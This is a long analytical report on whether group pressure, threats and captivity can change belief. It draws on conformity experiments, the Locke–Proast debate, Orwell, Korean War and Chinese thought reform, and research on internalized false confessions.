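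Informational influence can be rational, even when people are judging lines. Suppose everyone makes mistakes independently at the control group's rate of 0.7%. If one other person disagrees with me, each of us is equally likely to be wrong. If two people agree with each other and disagree with me, then either I made one mistake or they made two, and the odds are about 140 to 1 that the mistake is mine. I can look again, which is why the situation is so uncomfortable. But if the second person is just copying the first, the odds are even again.

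The effect of adding opponents roughly fits this reasoning, as Asch's results show:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 37.1% | 31.2% |

A single opponent had almost no effect on participants' answers, and opponents beyond the third added little. Many participants suspected that the others were following the first speaker. If so, a majority of fifteen is hardly better evidence than a majority of three. However, the fear of standing alone could produce the same pattern, so these figures can't separate the effect of that fear from the effect of treating the majority's answers as evidence.

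Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them by changing the social setting. In their version of the line task, each of 101 students faced three opponents over 24 critical trials. Students who sat with the others and spoke aloud were wrong about 30% of the time. Students in separate booths, who pressed buttons and saw what they thought were the others' answers as lights on a panel, were wrong about 25% of the time. The drop was much smaller than in Asch's written version, perhaps because many students in the booths didn't realize that their answers were anonymous.

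In another version, the students in booths learned that the five most accurate groups out of twenty would win theatre tickets. Following a wrong majority could only hurt the group's chances, but the error rate rose to 52%. Seven of these 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, which suggests normative influence. But the prize also gave them reason to think the others were trying hard to be accurate, so informational influence may have risen too.

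Students resisted group pressure best when they wrote down their own answer before hearing anyone else's. Those who did this were wrong only 6% to 11% of the time, including those who knew that nobody would collect what they wrote.

### Replications, money and politics

Some later researchers suspected that Asch had measured the conformism of 1950s America. When Perrin and Spencer (1980) repeated the experiment with British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry, a participant joined the wrong majority on only one of 396 trials, according to Simply Psychology. Students trained in measurement may be unusually hard to sway about the length of a line. *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, reports that Bond and Smith's 1996 review of 133 studies found that the effect had weakened over time and was larger in collectivist cultures.

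People still conform to the majority in Asch's line experiment. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which participants followed the majority on 35.4% of critical trials.

The other replication listed there is Franzen and Mader's *The power of social influence* (2023). They recruited 210 people at the University of Bern. Each sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines, six of them critical. Participants who received a flat fee were wrong 33% of the time, while those who earned an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer were wrong 25% of the time.

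Paying participants for correct answers should make compliance less attractive to those who know the right answer, but it gives those who sincerely believe the group no reason to disagree with it. The drop in errors from 33% to 25% therefore suggests that some of the errors were compliance. The remaining 25% could reflect belief, or compliance by people who would rather give up a franc than be embarrassed.

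An earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader describe, varied both the reward and the difficulty of the task. Money roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. One would expect this if people follow a group on easy questions mainly to fit in, and on hard ones because they think the group might know the answer. The experiment had only 90 participants across four conditions, so it is weak evidence for the reversal.

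Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power in Switzerland. On the union question, 72% of participants said yes when the confederates said yes, compared with 29% when the confederates said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38%.

The 38% figure compares a group pushed towards yes with a group pushed towards no, so it doesn't mean that 38% of people gave up their opinion. Nobody answered without pressure, but if the two pushes were equally strong, each moved about 19 people in 100. Participants also gave their answers aloud, and the researchers didn't ask the political questions again in private. Many of the students may have had no firm view about trade unions, and someone with no view can say yes to be agreeable without lying or being persuaded.

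### When the group's answer lasts

Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s are better evidence that groups can change beliefs. He used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who estimated the movement alone each settled on their own typical distance. When they gave estimates aloud in groups of two or three, their answers converged. Those who started in a group and were later tested alone kept to the group's range, and Rohrer and colleagues (1954) found that such estimates persisted a year later.

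Participants had nobody to please in the solitary tests, so compliance is a poor explanation. Sherif's participants had little evidence apart from each other's answers, whereas Asch's could look at the lines. Still, Sherif's participants already believed the light was moving because of the illusion. The group only gave them a number for movement they found hard to measure, and they may have held that number without much confidence. Marta is closer to Sherif's participants than to Asch's, since she can't see whether a solvent is harmless. If twenty colleagues say it is, she could still believe them after she leaves the job.

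Gregory Berns and colleagues (2005) used brain imaging to study whether a group can change what people perceive. Participants in a scanner saw the answers of four other people, who were actors, and then judged whether two three-dimensional shapes were the same object rotated. Participants were wrong about 14% of the time when they judged alone and 41% of the time when the group was wrong. Going along with the group's wrong answers was associated with changes in activity towards the back of the brain, in areas used for vision and for mentally rotating shapes. The researchers took this as a sign that the group had altered participants' perception.

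The scans don't establish that, because the same areas also respond to attention and effort. Their activity could change because someone checked the shapes again or gave up rotating them. The task was also much harder than Asch's, so participants had more reason to be unsure of their answers. Participants were wrong about a third of the time even when the false answers supposedly came from computers, which may be more informative than the scans. People have little reason to seek a computer's approval, so much of the group's effect was probably informational.

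### Groups of AI agents

If people treat machines only as sources of information, several AI agents should influence them less than several people would. An experiment by Vollmer and colleagues (2018) partly supports this. Adults doing Asch's task went along with a human majority but not with three small humanoid robots, while children aged seven to nine often gave the robots' wrong answers.

Group pressure may work differently in conversation than when people call out numbers. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, keeping the content of the conversation the same. People who talked with several agents felt more social pressure, and their opinions moved further towards the agents' position. Since the content was the same, the extra movement came from the apparent number of speakers. That number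 is very weak evidence for the agents' position if they all run on the same model, because they are likely to share its mistakes.

The researchers asked people to rate their own views before and after the conversation. These ratings are closer to private belief than answers called out in front of a group. But participants who felt pressed to agree during the conversation could have kept agreeing in their ratings a few minutes later. A better test would be to use Sherif's method and ask each person again, alone, some weeks after the agents have gone.

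## Whether threats and captivity can change belief

Unlike the majorities in Asch's experiments, governments can punish people who disagree with them, and in the seventeenth century they often used fines, prison and soldiers to bring people into the official church. The English philosopher John Locke wrote *A Letter Concerning Toleration* in Holland in 1685, just after Louis XIV of France had withdrawn the legal protection of French Protestants. The letter, published in 1689, contains the best-known argument that threats cannot change belief.

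### Locke's argument and Proast's reply

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Force acts on the will. It gives people a reason to choose one act over another.
2. Belief does not obey the will. People can't believe a claim just because it would pay them to.
3. So force cannot produce belief.

Locke added that God accepts worship only from people who believe in it, so someone who goes to church to avoid a fine gains nothing and adds hypocrisy to his other sins. Rulers may argue with their subjects, as anyone may, but confiscation, prison and torture can't change what a person believes.

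The claim that belief can't be forced doesn't by itself favour toleration. Vernon explains in *Locke on Toleration* that Locke had used it in the early 1660s to argue against toleration. Locke argued that subjects should put up with a compulsory form of worship because the ruler commanded only their behaviour and left their consciences alone.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, accepted both premises but rejected the conclusion. In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), he agreed that force can't convince anyone directly. But he argued that force can help "indirectly and at a distance", because penalties can make people consider arguments they would otherwise avoid, and those arguments can convince them.

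Proast thought that most people take their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire. They study only their own side's case, grow surer of it, and get angry with anyone who proposes a fair examination of both sides. Such people ignore friendly advice, he thought, but an inconvenience might make them ask whether a religion they have never examined is worth the trouble. He ruled out burning, maiming and starving people, partly because cruelty makes victims and onlookers despise the persecutor's religion without examining it. He wanted only enough force to make a person of ordinary sense weigh the question, but he declined to say how much.

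On Proast's account, Marta's manager could not convince her that the solvent is harmless by threatening to fire her unless she believes it. He might do better by docking her pay unless she attends a weekly talk by the company's chemist. If she came away convinced, the chemist's arguments would have changed her mind, though she would have heard them because of the threat.

### What Locke conceded

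Locke answered within months, in *A Second Letter Concerning Toleration* (1690). He granted that force may sometimes do good indirectly, as losing an estate may make a proud man humble, but denied that this gives a ruler the right to use it. He compared such force to running a man through with a sword, which has been known to save a life by opening a hidden abscess but does not count as surgery.

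Locke also doubted that the laws Proast defended had much to do with making people think. They punished everyone outside the national church, including people who had studied the question for years, and left thoughtless churchgoers alone. He compared this to punishing everyone who stammers to stop people swearing. Officials did not ask new conformists whether they had been convinced, and some men took the sacrament to keep their posts or to get a licence to sell ale. In this report's terms, the laws aimed at compliance. A state that may punish people until they have considered arguments "sufficient to convince them" may also punish them until they agree.

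Locke's most important reply was that Proast's method works equally well for falsehood. Every ruler believes his own religion and will send dissenters to his own clergy. Locke reckoned that perhaps one ruler in a hundred has the right religion, and that most people can't find the flaws in a learned man's arguments. Indirect force would therefore lead many more people into error than out of it. Proast stood by his phrase about indirect help in *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691). Locke then asked, in *A Third Letter for Toleration* (1692), how a ruler could fulfil a duty to promote only the true religion if he could not know which one it was.

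This is a strong reason not to give rulers such a power. But by giving it, Locke also abandons the claim that force can't produce belief, because a method that leads people into error changes what they believe. By 1690 he was in effect warning that a persuader with power over people can lead them to believe falsehoods.

### Waldron and Locke's defenders

Jeremy Waldron, who brought Proast's objection back into philosophy, called Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing" in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988). A state that can't command belief can still control the information from which people form beliefs, by burning heretical books or making people learn a catechism or read approved texts every day. Someone who has seen only one side's evidence may sincerely believe that side without having obeyed any order to believe it.

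Some of Locke's defenders answer that he was mainly arguing about something else. Bou-Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, takes his main point to be that coercion can't give people the right intentions, whatever it does to their beliefs. Stanton (2006), in *Locke and the Politics and Theology of Toleration*, argues that Locke mostly wanted to show that force was unnecessary, since people can find religious truth on their own. Stanton also points out that the persecutors had never claimed to force belief. The clergyman Richard Baxter, for example, wrote that magistrates can't make men believe but must make them learn. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, thinks that both Waldron and Bou-Habib misread Locke.

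These readings may save Locke's case for toleration, but they don't support the claim that threats have no effect on belief. If Stanton is right, Locke and his opponents both assumed that force alone was insufficient, and disagreed about whether it was a useful preparation for something else.

*Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* (2015) offers a defence of Locke that does bear on psychology. On this reading, Locke thought persecution usually fails because it makes its victims distrust and resent the persecutor, and people seldom convert to the religion of someone they resent. This is a prediction about how people react, and it doesn't depend on whether belief obeys the will. Proast had made the same prediction about severe punishments, and Locke extended it to mild ones, arguing that any punishment feels harsh to someone who has done nothing wrong. The remaining dispute is about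 how much resentment a given penalty causes and whether that resentment outweighs the effect of hearing the arguments, which nobody can settle by analysing the concept of belief.

### What kind of control people have over belief

The philosopher William Alston tested Locke's second premise by asking his readers to try to believe, right now, that the United States is still a British colony. He then imagined a $500 million reward for succeeding. Alston was sure he couldn't do it and doubted that anyone could.

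He distinguished four kinds of control a person might have, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with everyday cases:

| Kind of control | Example in action | Example in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | picturing a pink elephant | believing a claim just by deciding to |
| Immediate but not basic | switching on a light | opening a book to find out the first word on page 3 |
| Long-range | training for a marathon | changing one's reading and company in order to come to believe something |
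| Indirect influence | habits that shape character | seeing relatives with other politics, and drifting towards their views without meaning to |

Even philosophers who deny that anyone has the basic kind of control over belief generally agree that people have some indirect influence. Locke himself allowed that people can direct their attention, gather evidence and decide to reflect. Proast's penalties operate at this level. (Ordinary people seem readier than philosophers to say that beliefs can be chosen, as some survey experiments have found.)

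Alston's thought experiment shows that he couldn't believe at will, and Bernard Williams tried to show that nobody could. Williams argued that someone who could believe a claim regardless of its truth would know she had this power, and so would have to regard one of her own beliefs as unconnected to its truth. But to believe something is to take it to be true. Pamela Hieronymi put the point in terms of reasons, arguing that a bribe or a threat may show that a belief would be good to have but has no bearing on whether the belief is correct.

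Jonathan Bennett found a flaw in Williams's argument. He imagined a people called the Credamites, who can occasionally make themselves believe something for which they have some inconclusive evidence. They immediately forget having done so, and the belief then seems to them like any other. The story contains no contradiction. Real people don't forget so readily, but a prisoner who has repeated a claim for two years might forget how much of his reason for first saying it was fear.

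Other philosophers think that people can choose what to believe when the evidence is evenly balanced. In Carl Ginet's example, a driver fifty miles from home decides to believe that she locked the front door. If this is possible, a threat might sway someone who is undecided. A threat wouldn't help O'Brien, the interrogator in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), because his prisoner can see the answer.

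Bennett also remarked that a bribe couldn't make him believe in UFOs, whereas isolation and propaganda might. The bribe fails for the reason Hieronymi gives. Isolation and propaganda don't require him to decide to believe anything. Isolation removes the people who would have laughed at the idea, propaganda supplies a steady flow of apparent evidence, and he forms the belief in the usual way from the evidence he has left.

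The example exposes a gap in Locke's argument. If belief doesn't obey the will, nobody can believe on command. But to conclude that force can't produce belief, Locke must also assume that force works only through the victim's choices. A jailer can keep a prisoner awake, take away his newspapers and decide who shares his cell, all without the prisoner's cooperation. Captivity lets the captor change what evidence the prisoner has, which a threat alone doesn't do.

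### Winston Smith and the five fingers

Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* imagines an extreme case of coerced belief. Winston Smith writes in a secret diary that freedom is the freedom to say that two plus two make four. The ruling Party arrests him and straps him to a machine that causes pain. O'Brien, a Party official, then holds up four fingers and asks how many there are if the Party says there are five.

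Winston says four, and O'Brien turns up the pain. Winston soon shouts "five", but O'Brien rejects the answer because Winston is lying and still thinks there are four. Winston then says that he would see five if he could and is trying to. O'Brien asks whether he wants to see five or only to persuade O'Brien that he does. Winston wants to really see five, but he still can't. Up to this point the scene fits Locke's view, since Winston's overwhelming motive to believe produces first a lie and then a sincere but useless effort.

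After more pain, Winston honestly doesn't know how many fingers there are. O'Brien later uses a different machine, which seems to leave a gap in Winston's mind. He tells Winston that he will see five fingers, and for a moment Winston does. Winston later remembers that during that moment, two and two could have been three as easily as five. Back in his cell, he writes "TWO AND TWO MAKE FIVE" and trains himself not to notice objections.

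In Orwell's novel, pain makes Winston willing, but the change comes through damage to his mind, his dependence on O'Brien and his own later practice, so the novel doesn't show a threat producing a belief. It is also unclear what Winston ends up believing. Someone who really thought that two and two make five would expect to find five coins after putting down two pairs, and would miscount his change. Orwell saw this difficulty, since a forbidden book in the novel explains that two and two may make five in politics or religion but must make four in designing a gun.

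Richard Rorty and James Conant disagree about what O'Brien is trying to do. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), Rorty argued that O'Brien wants to break Winston, and that it doesn't matter whether the sum is false. Winston breaks because he is made to believe something for no reason. The new belief fits none of his others, so he can no longer tell himself a coherent story about who he is. Rorty added that a truth would have served as well, if believing it would have broken him. What matters to Rorty about "two and two make four" is that people should be able to say what they believe without getting hurt.

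Conant replied in "Freedom, Cruelty, and Truth" (2000) that this leaves out what frightened Orwell. The Party wants people to lose the ability to check a claim against the facts for themselves, so that they can consult only the Party. On Conant's reading, Winston's freedom to say that two and two make four is his freedom to answer according to how many fingers there are. A person who loses the idea of truth also loses that freedom, because they are the same ability.

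Conant's and Rorty's readings each have support in the book. O'Brien lectures Winston at length on the doctrine that the past and the laws of nature exist only in the mind of the Party, which is hard to explain if truth is beside the point. But Winston finally gives way in Room 101, where a cage of rats makes him beg O'Brien to torture his lover Julia instead. That scene is about betrayal and involves no false statement about the world. Conant's reading explains the choice of sum better, since anyone can check it by counting, and Rorty's explains why O'Brien doesn't stop once Winston accepts it.

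Either way, the scene is a poor model of ordinary deception. A liar needs his victim to reason from what he tells her to the conclusion he wants. O'Brien wrecks his victim's reasoning, and a man who would accept three fingers as readily as five has lost the ability to hold beliefs about their number more than he has gained a false one. Orwell also invented the machine, so the scene can't show whether anyone could do this to a real prisoner.

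### American prisoners in Korea

A year after Orwell's novel appeared, the journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" to American readers to describe the methods of China's new Communist government. The word became famous during the Korean War, when captured Americans broadcast appeals for peace and some airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs.

Chinese and North Korean forces captured about 7,100 Americans. Around 2,700 died, most in the first year, from cold, hunger, untreated wounds and disease. The Chinese ran most of the permanent camps and tried to win the survivors over. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed released prisoners at the port of Inchon in August 1953 and on the ship home. He described the programme in "The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War" (1956).

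Schein found that the Chinese used few exotic methods. They separated officers and sergeants from the other men and moved anyone who began to act as a leader. They recruited informers, so prisoners stopped confiding in each other. They held back letters from home. Prisoners had to sit through long lectures on the evils of American capitalism and then discuss them in groups until they gave acceptable answers. Instructors started with small requests, such as copying out a mild criticism of the United States, and built up to signed statements and broadcasts. Men who cooperated got extra food, cigarettes and hints of early release.

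Much of this resembles the versions of Asch's experiments in which the subject had no ally. A man who privately thought a lecture was nonsense couldn't easily find out whether anyone agreed with him. The camp's methods also resemble Proast's proposal, since the camp used penalties to make people listen to arguments they would otherwise have avoided.

The results for behaviour and belief were very different. Julius Segal's 1956 study for the Army, based on the files of nearly 600 returned soldiers, classed about 15% as having collaborated significantly and 5% as active resisters. The other 80% had mostly tried to stay out of trouble, though many had signed a petition or recorded a message that the Chinese could use. A Defense Department committee reported in 1955 that 192 of the 4,428 men who came home (about 4%) could be charged with serious offences against their comrades or their country.

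When the war ended, 21 American prisoners refused to go home, about one in 200 of the survivors. Some had reasons to stay other than a change of belief. Some had informed on other prisoners and had reason to fear a court martial. Clarence Adams, a black soldier from Memphis, said he hoped for better treatment in China than he had known in the segregated South. Most of the 21 later left China.

Refusals on the other side show how little such a choice reveals about a prisoner's beliefs. About two thirds of the roughly 21,000 Chinese soldiers in United Nations camps refused to return to Communist China. Some had served in the defeated Nationalist army and had never been Communists. In several compounds, anti-Communist prisoners beat or killed men who wanted to go home. A man could therefore refuse repatriation out of conviction, fear of his own government, or fear of other prisoners.

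The prisoners' attitudes changed more than you would guess from the number of refusals. Henry Segal, an Army psychiatrist who examined returning prisoners, reported in 1954 that many disliked their captors but praised what the Communists had done in China. Some thought communism was wrong for America but good for Asia. The men knew a lot about America and almost nothing about China, which may be why the lectures worked better when they were about China.

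The airmen's confessions are a harder case. About three dozen airmen confessed to germ warfare, and those who came home retracted their confessions. The most senior was Frank Schwable, a Marine colonel who went through months of isolation, cold and questioning. He said afterwards that he had never been convinced his unit used germ weapons, and knew that it hadn't. But the meetings and missions he had made up for his interrogators had come to feel real to him. "The words were mine, but the thoughts were theirs," he told a military inquiry. If his account is right, he kept his belief on the main point but became less sure that the details he had invented were false.

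His account came from a man whose career depended on it, and all the Korean evidence has the same problem. Nobody had measured the men's opinions before capture. Military investigators questioned them on their return, at the height of American anti-communism, when it was dangerous to admit any remaining sympathy, so their answers would hide some conversions. But men accused of collaborating had a motive to say that their captors had overpowered their minds, which would exaggerate the number. The records show fairly clearly that many men complied. They are weaker evidence about belief, but they suggest that some men changed their views about China and very few became Communists. This fits Mercier's general view that people are hard to fool, but it could also be because overworked instructors ran the programme in crowded camps.

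### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

Chinese prisons applied much more pressure to each person. In the early 1950s the government arrested foreign missionaries, doctors, teachers and businessmen as spies and subjected them to what it called thought reform. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 of these Westerners in Hong Kong soon after their release, along with 15 Chinese who had been through similar programmes, mostly in special colleges. He published the results in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961).

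One of them was a French doctor whom Lifton calls Charles Vincent. Interrogators questioned him at night and demanded that he confess to spying. By day his cellmates, who had to prove their own progress, stood around him shouting that he was a spy. He wore chains and couldn't feed himself properly, and his captors kept him awake for more than a week. He made up acts of espionage, found that his stories contradicted each other, and then learned to describe real conversations the way his captors wanted. For example, he reported a casual remark to a friend about troop movements as passing on military intelligence. When he cooperated, they took off the chains and let him sleep. After that he spent most of each day in group study, criticizing himself and others, until his release after three and a half years.

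Vincent told Lifton that he had begun to believe what he was saying, but that it was a special kind of belief: "You are not absolutely convinced, but you accept it". Each time he disagreed, the trouble started again. This sounds like what philosophers call acceptance, except that he had no privacy in which to examine it. Unlike Marta, who could put on her respirator when the manager left the room, Vincent was always with cellmates who watched his face and tone for signs of insincerity.

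Most of the Westerners were confused when Lifton met them, and unsure which of their opinions were their own. Only a few came out as apparent converts, defending their captors and their own imprisonment. A somewhat larger group seemed to have resisted, though Lifton thought some of them had been more affected than they admitted. When he followed up some of his subjects three or four years later, most had become more critical of communism than they had been on release. The more common lasting effects were anxiety, guilt and a grudging respect for the Communists' energy.

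Allyn and Adele Rickett, two American students arrested in Beijing in 1951, are the best-known exception. On their release in 1955, they told reporters that they had been spies and had deserved prison. They repeated this in a memoir, *Prisoners of Liberation* (1957), written in the United States, where saying so did not benefit them. They had passed information to American officials. Prison changed their view of what those acts meant and how wrong they were, and the change outlasted the pressure. This isn't the same as planting a false memory, and it may not even count as leading them into a falsehood, since "spy" was arguably accurate.

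Lifton's sample was small and skewed. All 15 of the Chinese had left the country, and people who had become contented Communists through thought reform were much less likely to be in Hong Kong to meet him. The Westerners had been expelled into a society that rejected what they had learned in prison. A low rate of lasting conversion among these 40 people is compatible with a much higher rate among the millions who stayed in China.

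### Coercive persuasion

This difference is central to the theory that Schein, Inge Schneier and Curtis Barker set out in *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), a study of American civilians who had been in Chinese prisons. Schein borrowed its three stages from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. In the first, "unfreezing", the captors remove whatever supports a prisoner's view of himself: his job, his friends, his privacy and his certainty of being innocent. In the second, "changing", he looks for a way out of his distress and finds one in the outlook of cellmates whose beliefs have already changed more than his. He starts to see what they mean by "crime" and "the people", and by their definitions he is guilty. In the third, "refreezing", the people around him confirm the new outlook until it becomes stable.

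In Schein's account, force only keeps the person from leaving, and the persuasion is then much like persuasion elsewhere. He thought the same stages occurred in monasteries, military academies and some companies. His view is close to Proast's, but Proast expected the arguments to convince people once they were made to listen, while Schein attributed most of the change to relationships. A prisoner changes because the only people who can forgive him share a view of the world and will not accept him until he holds it too. Kelman called this process identification.

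The low number of converts refutes the popular version of brainwashing, in which captors can install any belief they like and the victim still holds it after going home, but not Schein's theory, which predicts that released prisoners will drift back once they lose the group that held the new beliefs in place. Most men in the Korean camps also went through only the first stage. Their captors broke up friendships and chains of command, but put few prisoners in a small cell with committed believers for years.

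The refreezing theory can explain almost any outcome. If a released prisoner keeps his new beliefs, its supporters can say they refroze, and if he drops them, that they didn't. A fair test would compare people who went through thought reform and then stayed among believers with similar people who left. But those who stayed in China in the 1950s were still under threat. A man who praised the Party in 1958 may have believed what he said or may have feared going back to prison, and an interviewer had no safe way to ask him which. The theory therefore predicts lasting change most firmly for the people whose sincerity was hardest to check. American defence lawyers later presented the theory to juries anyway, in the "brainwashing" defence.

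All this evidence is consistent with Locke's claim that nobody believes on command. Vincent and the airmen lied when their captors first demanded confessions, just as Winston did. But Locke's stronger claim, that force can't produce belief, is false if the Ricketts were sincere. Their captors held them for four years among people who thought they were criminals, and as far as anyone can tell, they came to believe it too, though not by choice.

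## Innocent suspects who came to believe they were guilty

Unlike the Ricketts, who had done what they confessed to, Peter Reilly falsely confessed to killing his mother, and for a time he seems to have believed he was guilty.

Reilly was 18 when he came home one night in September 1973, in Canaan, Connecticut, and found his mother, Barbara Gibbons, stabbed to death. He told the police he had nothing to do with it. They held him overnight and questioned him in the morning, though he hadn't slept. He asked for a polygraph, a machine that records signs of stress and that many people take for a reliable lie detector. He apparently expected the test to clear him, according to the encyclopedia entry *Peter A. Reilly Trial*. The police told him, falsely, that he had failed, and that the machine didn't make mistakes.

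*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) traces what Reilly said next. First he conceded, "This test is giving me doubts right now." Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." Later still he described slashing his mother's throat with a razor, as though he could remember it. *Time* reported that the process took 25 nearly sleepless hours. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, but prosecutors dropped the case after statements in their own files placed him elsewhere at about the time of the killing.

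The recordings suggest he was partly complying, since he became more eager to please his questioners as he became more confused. But "it really looks like I did it" is an odd thing to say just to please someone. He seems to have been working out from the evidence what he must have done.

He didn't reason badly, given what the police had told him. Suppose he first thought there was a 1% chance that he had killed his mother and forgotten it. If he believed that every guilty person fails the polygraph and that only one innocent person in 1,000 does, failing it should have raised that chance to about 91%. If he had believed that 15 innocent people in 100 fail, the chance should have risen only to about 6%. He also needed a reason to think he could forget a killing, or he would have started at zero. The police gave him one by suggesting that he had blocked it out.

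Michael Crowe, a 14-year-old Californian, came to believe he had killed his sister Stephanie, though he never formed a memory of doing it. Someone had stabbed her to death in her bed in 1998, and detectives confronted Michael with false evidence over several interrogations. "I'm not sure how I did it. All I know is I did it," he told them. When they pressed him for details, he warned them that he would be making the details up. Prosecutors dropped the charges after investigators found Stephanie's blood on a local drifter's clothes.

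In 1988, the daughters of Paul Ingram, a sheriff's deputy in Washington State, accused him of sexual abuse. He couldn't remember any abuse, but he thought his daughters wouldn't lie, and detectives encouraged him to believe that he had repressed it. He prayed, pictured the scenes and, over several months, described many memories, eventually including satanic rituals. Richard Ofshe, a sociologist advising the prosecution, then invented an incident and told Ingram that his children had reported it. Ingram didn't recall it at first, but he soon wrote a detailed confession. He pleaded guilty to rape and later tried to withdraw the plea, but failed. No court has cleared him, so only his confession to the incident Ofshe invented is good evidence of a false memory.

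### Three types of false confession

In 1985, the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman sorted false confessions into three types, drawing on the distinction between normative and informational influence that Deutsch and Gerard had used to explain conformity.

People make voluntary false confessions without any pressure from the police. After someone kidnapped the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son in 1932, about 200 people said they had done it. Some people want attention or punishment, but the most common motive may be to protect someone else. Malloy and colleagues (2014) surveyed young detainees, and 17% said they had falsely confessed to police, about half of them to protect another person.

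People who make compliant false confessions know they are innocent. They confess to sleep, make a phone call or go home, and the consequences seem distant by comparison. Five teenagers confessed to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park in 1989 after long interrogations, and retracted their confessions immediately. Juries convicted them anyway, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

In an internalized false confession, an innocent person comes to believe that he committed the crime, or at least that he may have. Reilly and Crowe are examples.

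False confessions of all kinds contribute to many known wrongful convictions. Kassin and colleagues report that 13% of the more than 3,600 people in the American National Registry of Exonerations had confessed, as had 23% of those in homicide cases. These counts leave out innocent people who never cleared themselves. They also don't separate people who believed their confessions from people who didn't, so nobody knows how common false confessions that the confessor believes are.

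Confessions often cannot be classified when nobody recorded the questioning. The law article *Coerced Internalized False Confessions and Police Interrogations* opens with John Perry, a seventeenth-century English servant. He said that his mother and brother had murdered his master, William Harrison, and that he had helped them get rid of the body. He claimed to have the string his brother had used. Perry later retracted all this and said he had been mad at the time, but the authorities executed all three of them. Harrison then turned up alive, so Perry's confession was false, but nobody knows whether he ever believed it.

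### How a suspect comes to believe it

In a 2007 chapter on internalized confessions, Kassin described a process with five steps:

1. The suspect is in a vulnerable state. He may be young, grieving, exhausted or unusually trusting, or the police may have isolated him.
2. Interrogators present false evidence of his guilt and tell him it is beyond doubt.
3. He can't reconcile this evidence with his memory. They offer him an explanation, such as shock, a blackout or repression.
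4. He infers that he must be guilty, and says so tentatively.
5. He tries to recall how he did it, and produces images and details that he may take for memories.

Crowe stopped at the fourth step, and Reilly reached the fifth. Richard Lapointe, a man with brain damage whom Connecticut detectives questioned about a 1987 murder, seems to have stopped at the fourth, like Crowe. The Lakeville Journal's *Barbara Gibbons and Peter Reilly 35 years after* quotes him as telling the detectives, "I killed her, but I don't remember being there."

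The third step depends on what Gisli Gudjonsson and James MacKeith called memory distrust in 1982. A suspect who loses confidence in his own memory starts to rely on other people to tell him what happened. Normally, having no memory of a crime is excellent evidence that a person didn't commit it, because he would remember. If he accepts that he had a blackout, his lack of memory no longer shows that he is innocent, and the story contradicts nothing he remembers. The story is most convincing when it fits the suspect's history. In 1986, Florida police questioned Tom Sawyer, a recovering alcoholic, about a neighbour's murder. Detectives suggested that he had killed her during a drunken blackout. He also thought that no guilty person could beat a polygraph. The police examiner objected to testing a man who had already spent hours under accusation, but a superior ordered him to go ahead. When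 Sawyer heard that he had failed, he concluded that he must have killed her.

In the fifth step, the suspect confuses the source of a memory. People don't keep a reliable record of where each mental image came from. According to the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues, they judge afterwards whether they saw something or imagined it, using clues such as how vivid and detailed the image is. If an interrogator asks a suspect to picture how he might have used the knife, the picture will seem more familiar the next time it comes to mind. Photographs of the scene and leading questions can then add accurate details to it. The suspect may eventually mistake this picture from the interrogation for a memory of the crime.

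Belief seems to come before memory in this process. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes a model by Mazzoni and colleagues in which a person first finds an event plausible, then believes that it happened, and only then accepts images of it as memories. Many people stop at the second stage, which is enough to produce a confession.

### An experiment with a crashed computer

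In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Kassin and Kiechel (1996) tried to reproduce the process in a laboratory. Each of 75 students typed letters that another person read aloud. The experimenter had warned them not to touch the ALT key, because a fault in the program would then crash the computer and lose the data. After a minute the computer seemed to crash, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. None had pressed it, and at first they all denied doing so.

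Some students had typed frantically and others slowly. The person reading the letters, who was secretly working for the researchers, said either that she had seen the student hit the key or that she hadn't seen what happened.

The experimenter then asked the student to sign a confession, with a phone call from the professor in charge as the penalty. Outside the room, someone who appeared to be the next participant asked what had gone wrong. The researchers counted students as having internalized guilt if they said without qualification that they had hit the key. Finally, the experimenter brought the students back and asked them to show how it had happened. Some invented details, such as hitting the key with the side of the hand just after a particular letter.

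| Group | Signed | Internalized guilt | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pace, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast pace, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow pace, false witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast pace, false witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |
| Everyone | 69% | 28% | 9% |

In the slow group without a witness, about a third of the students signed a confession, but none seemed to believe it, so they were only complying. The false witness affected belief much more than the fast pace did, raising the share of slow typists who believed they were guilty from 0% to 44%.

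The students had no reason to please the person who asked them outside the room, though a few might still have said "I hit the wrong key" because it was quicker than explaining a dispute to a stranger. The groups were also small, so the 35% who invented details in the last group were about six people.

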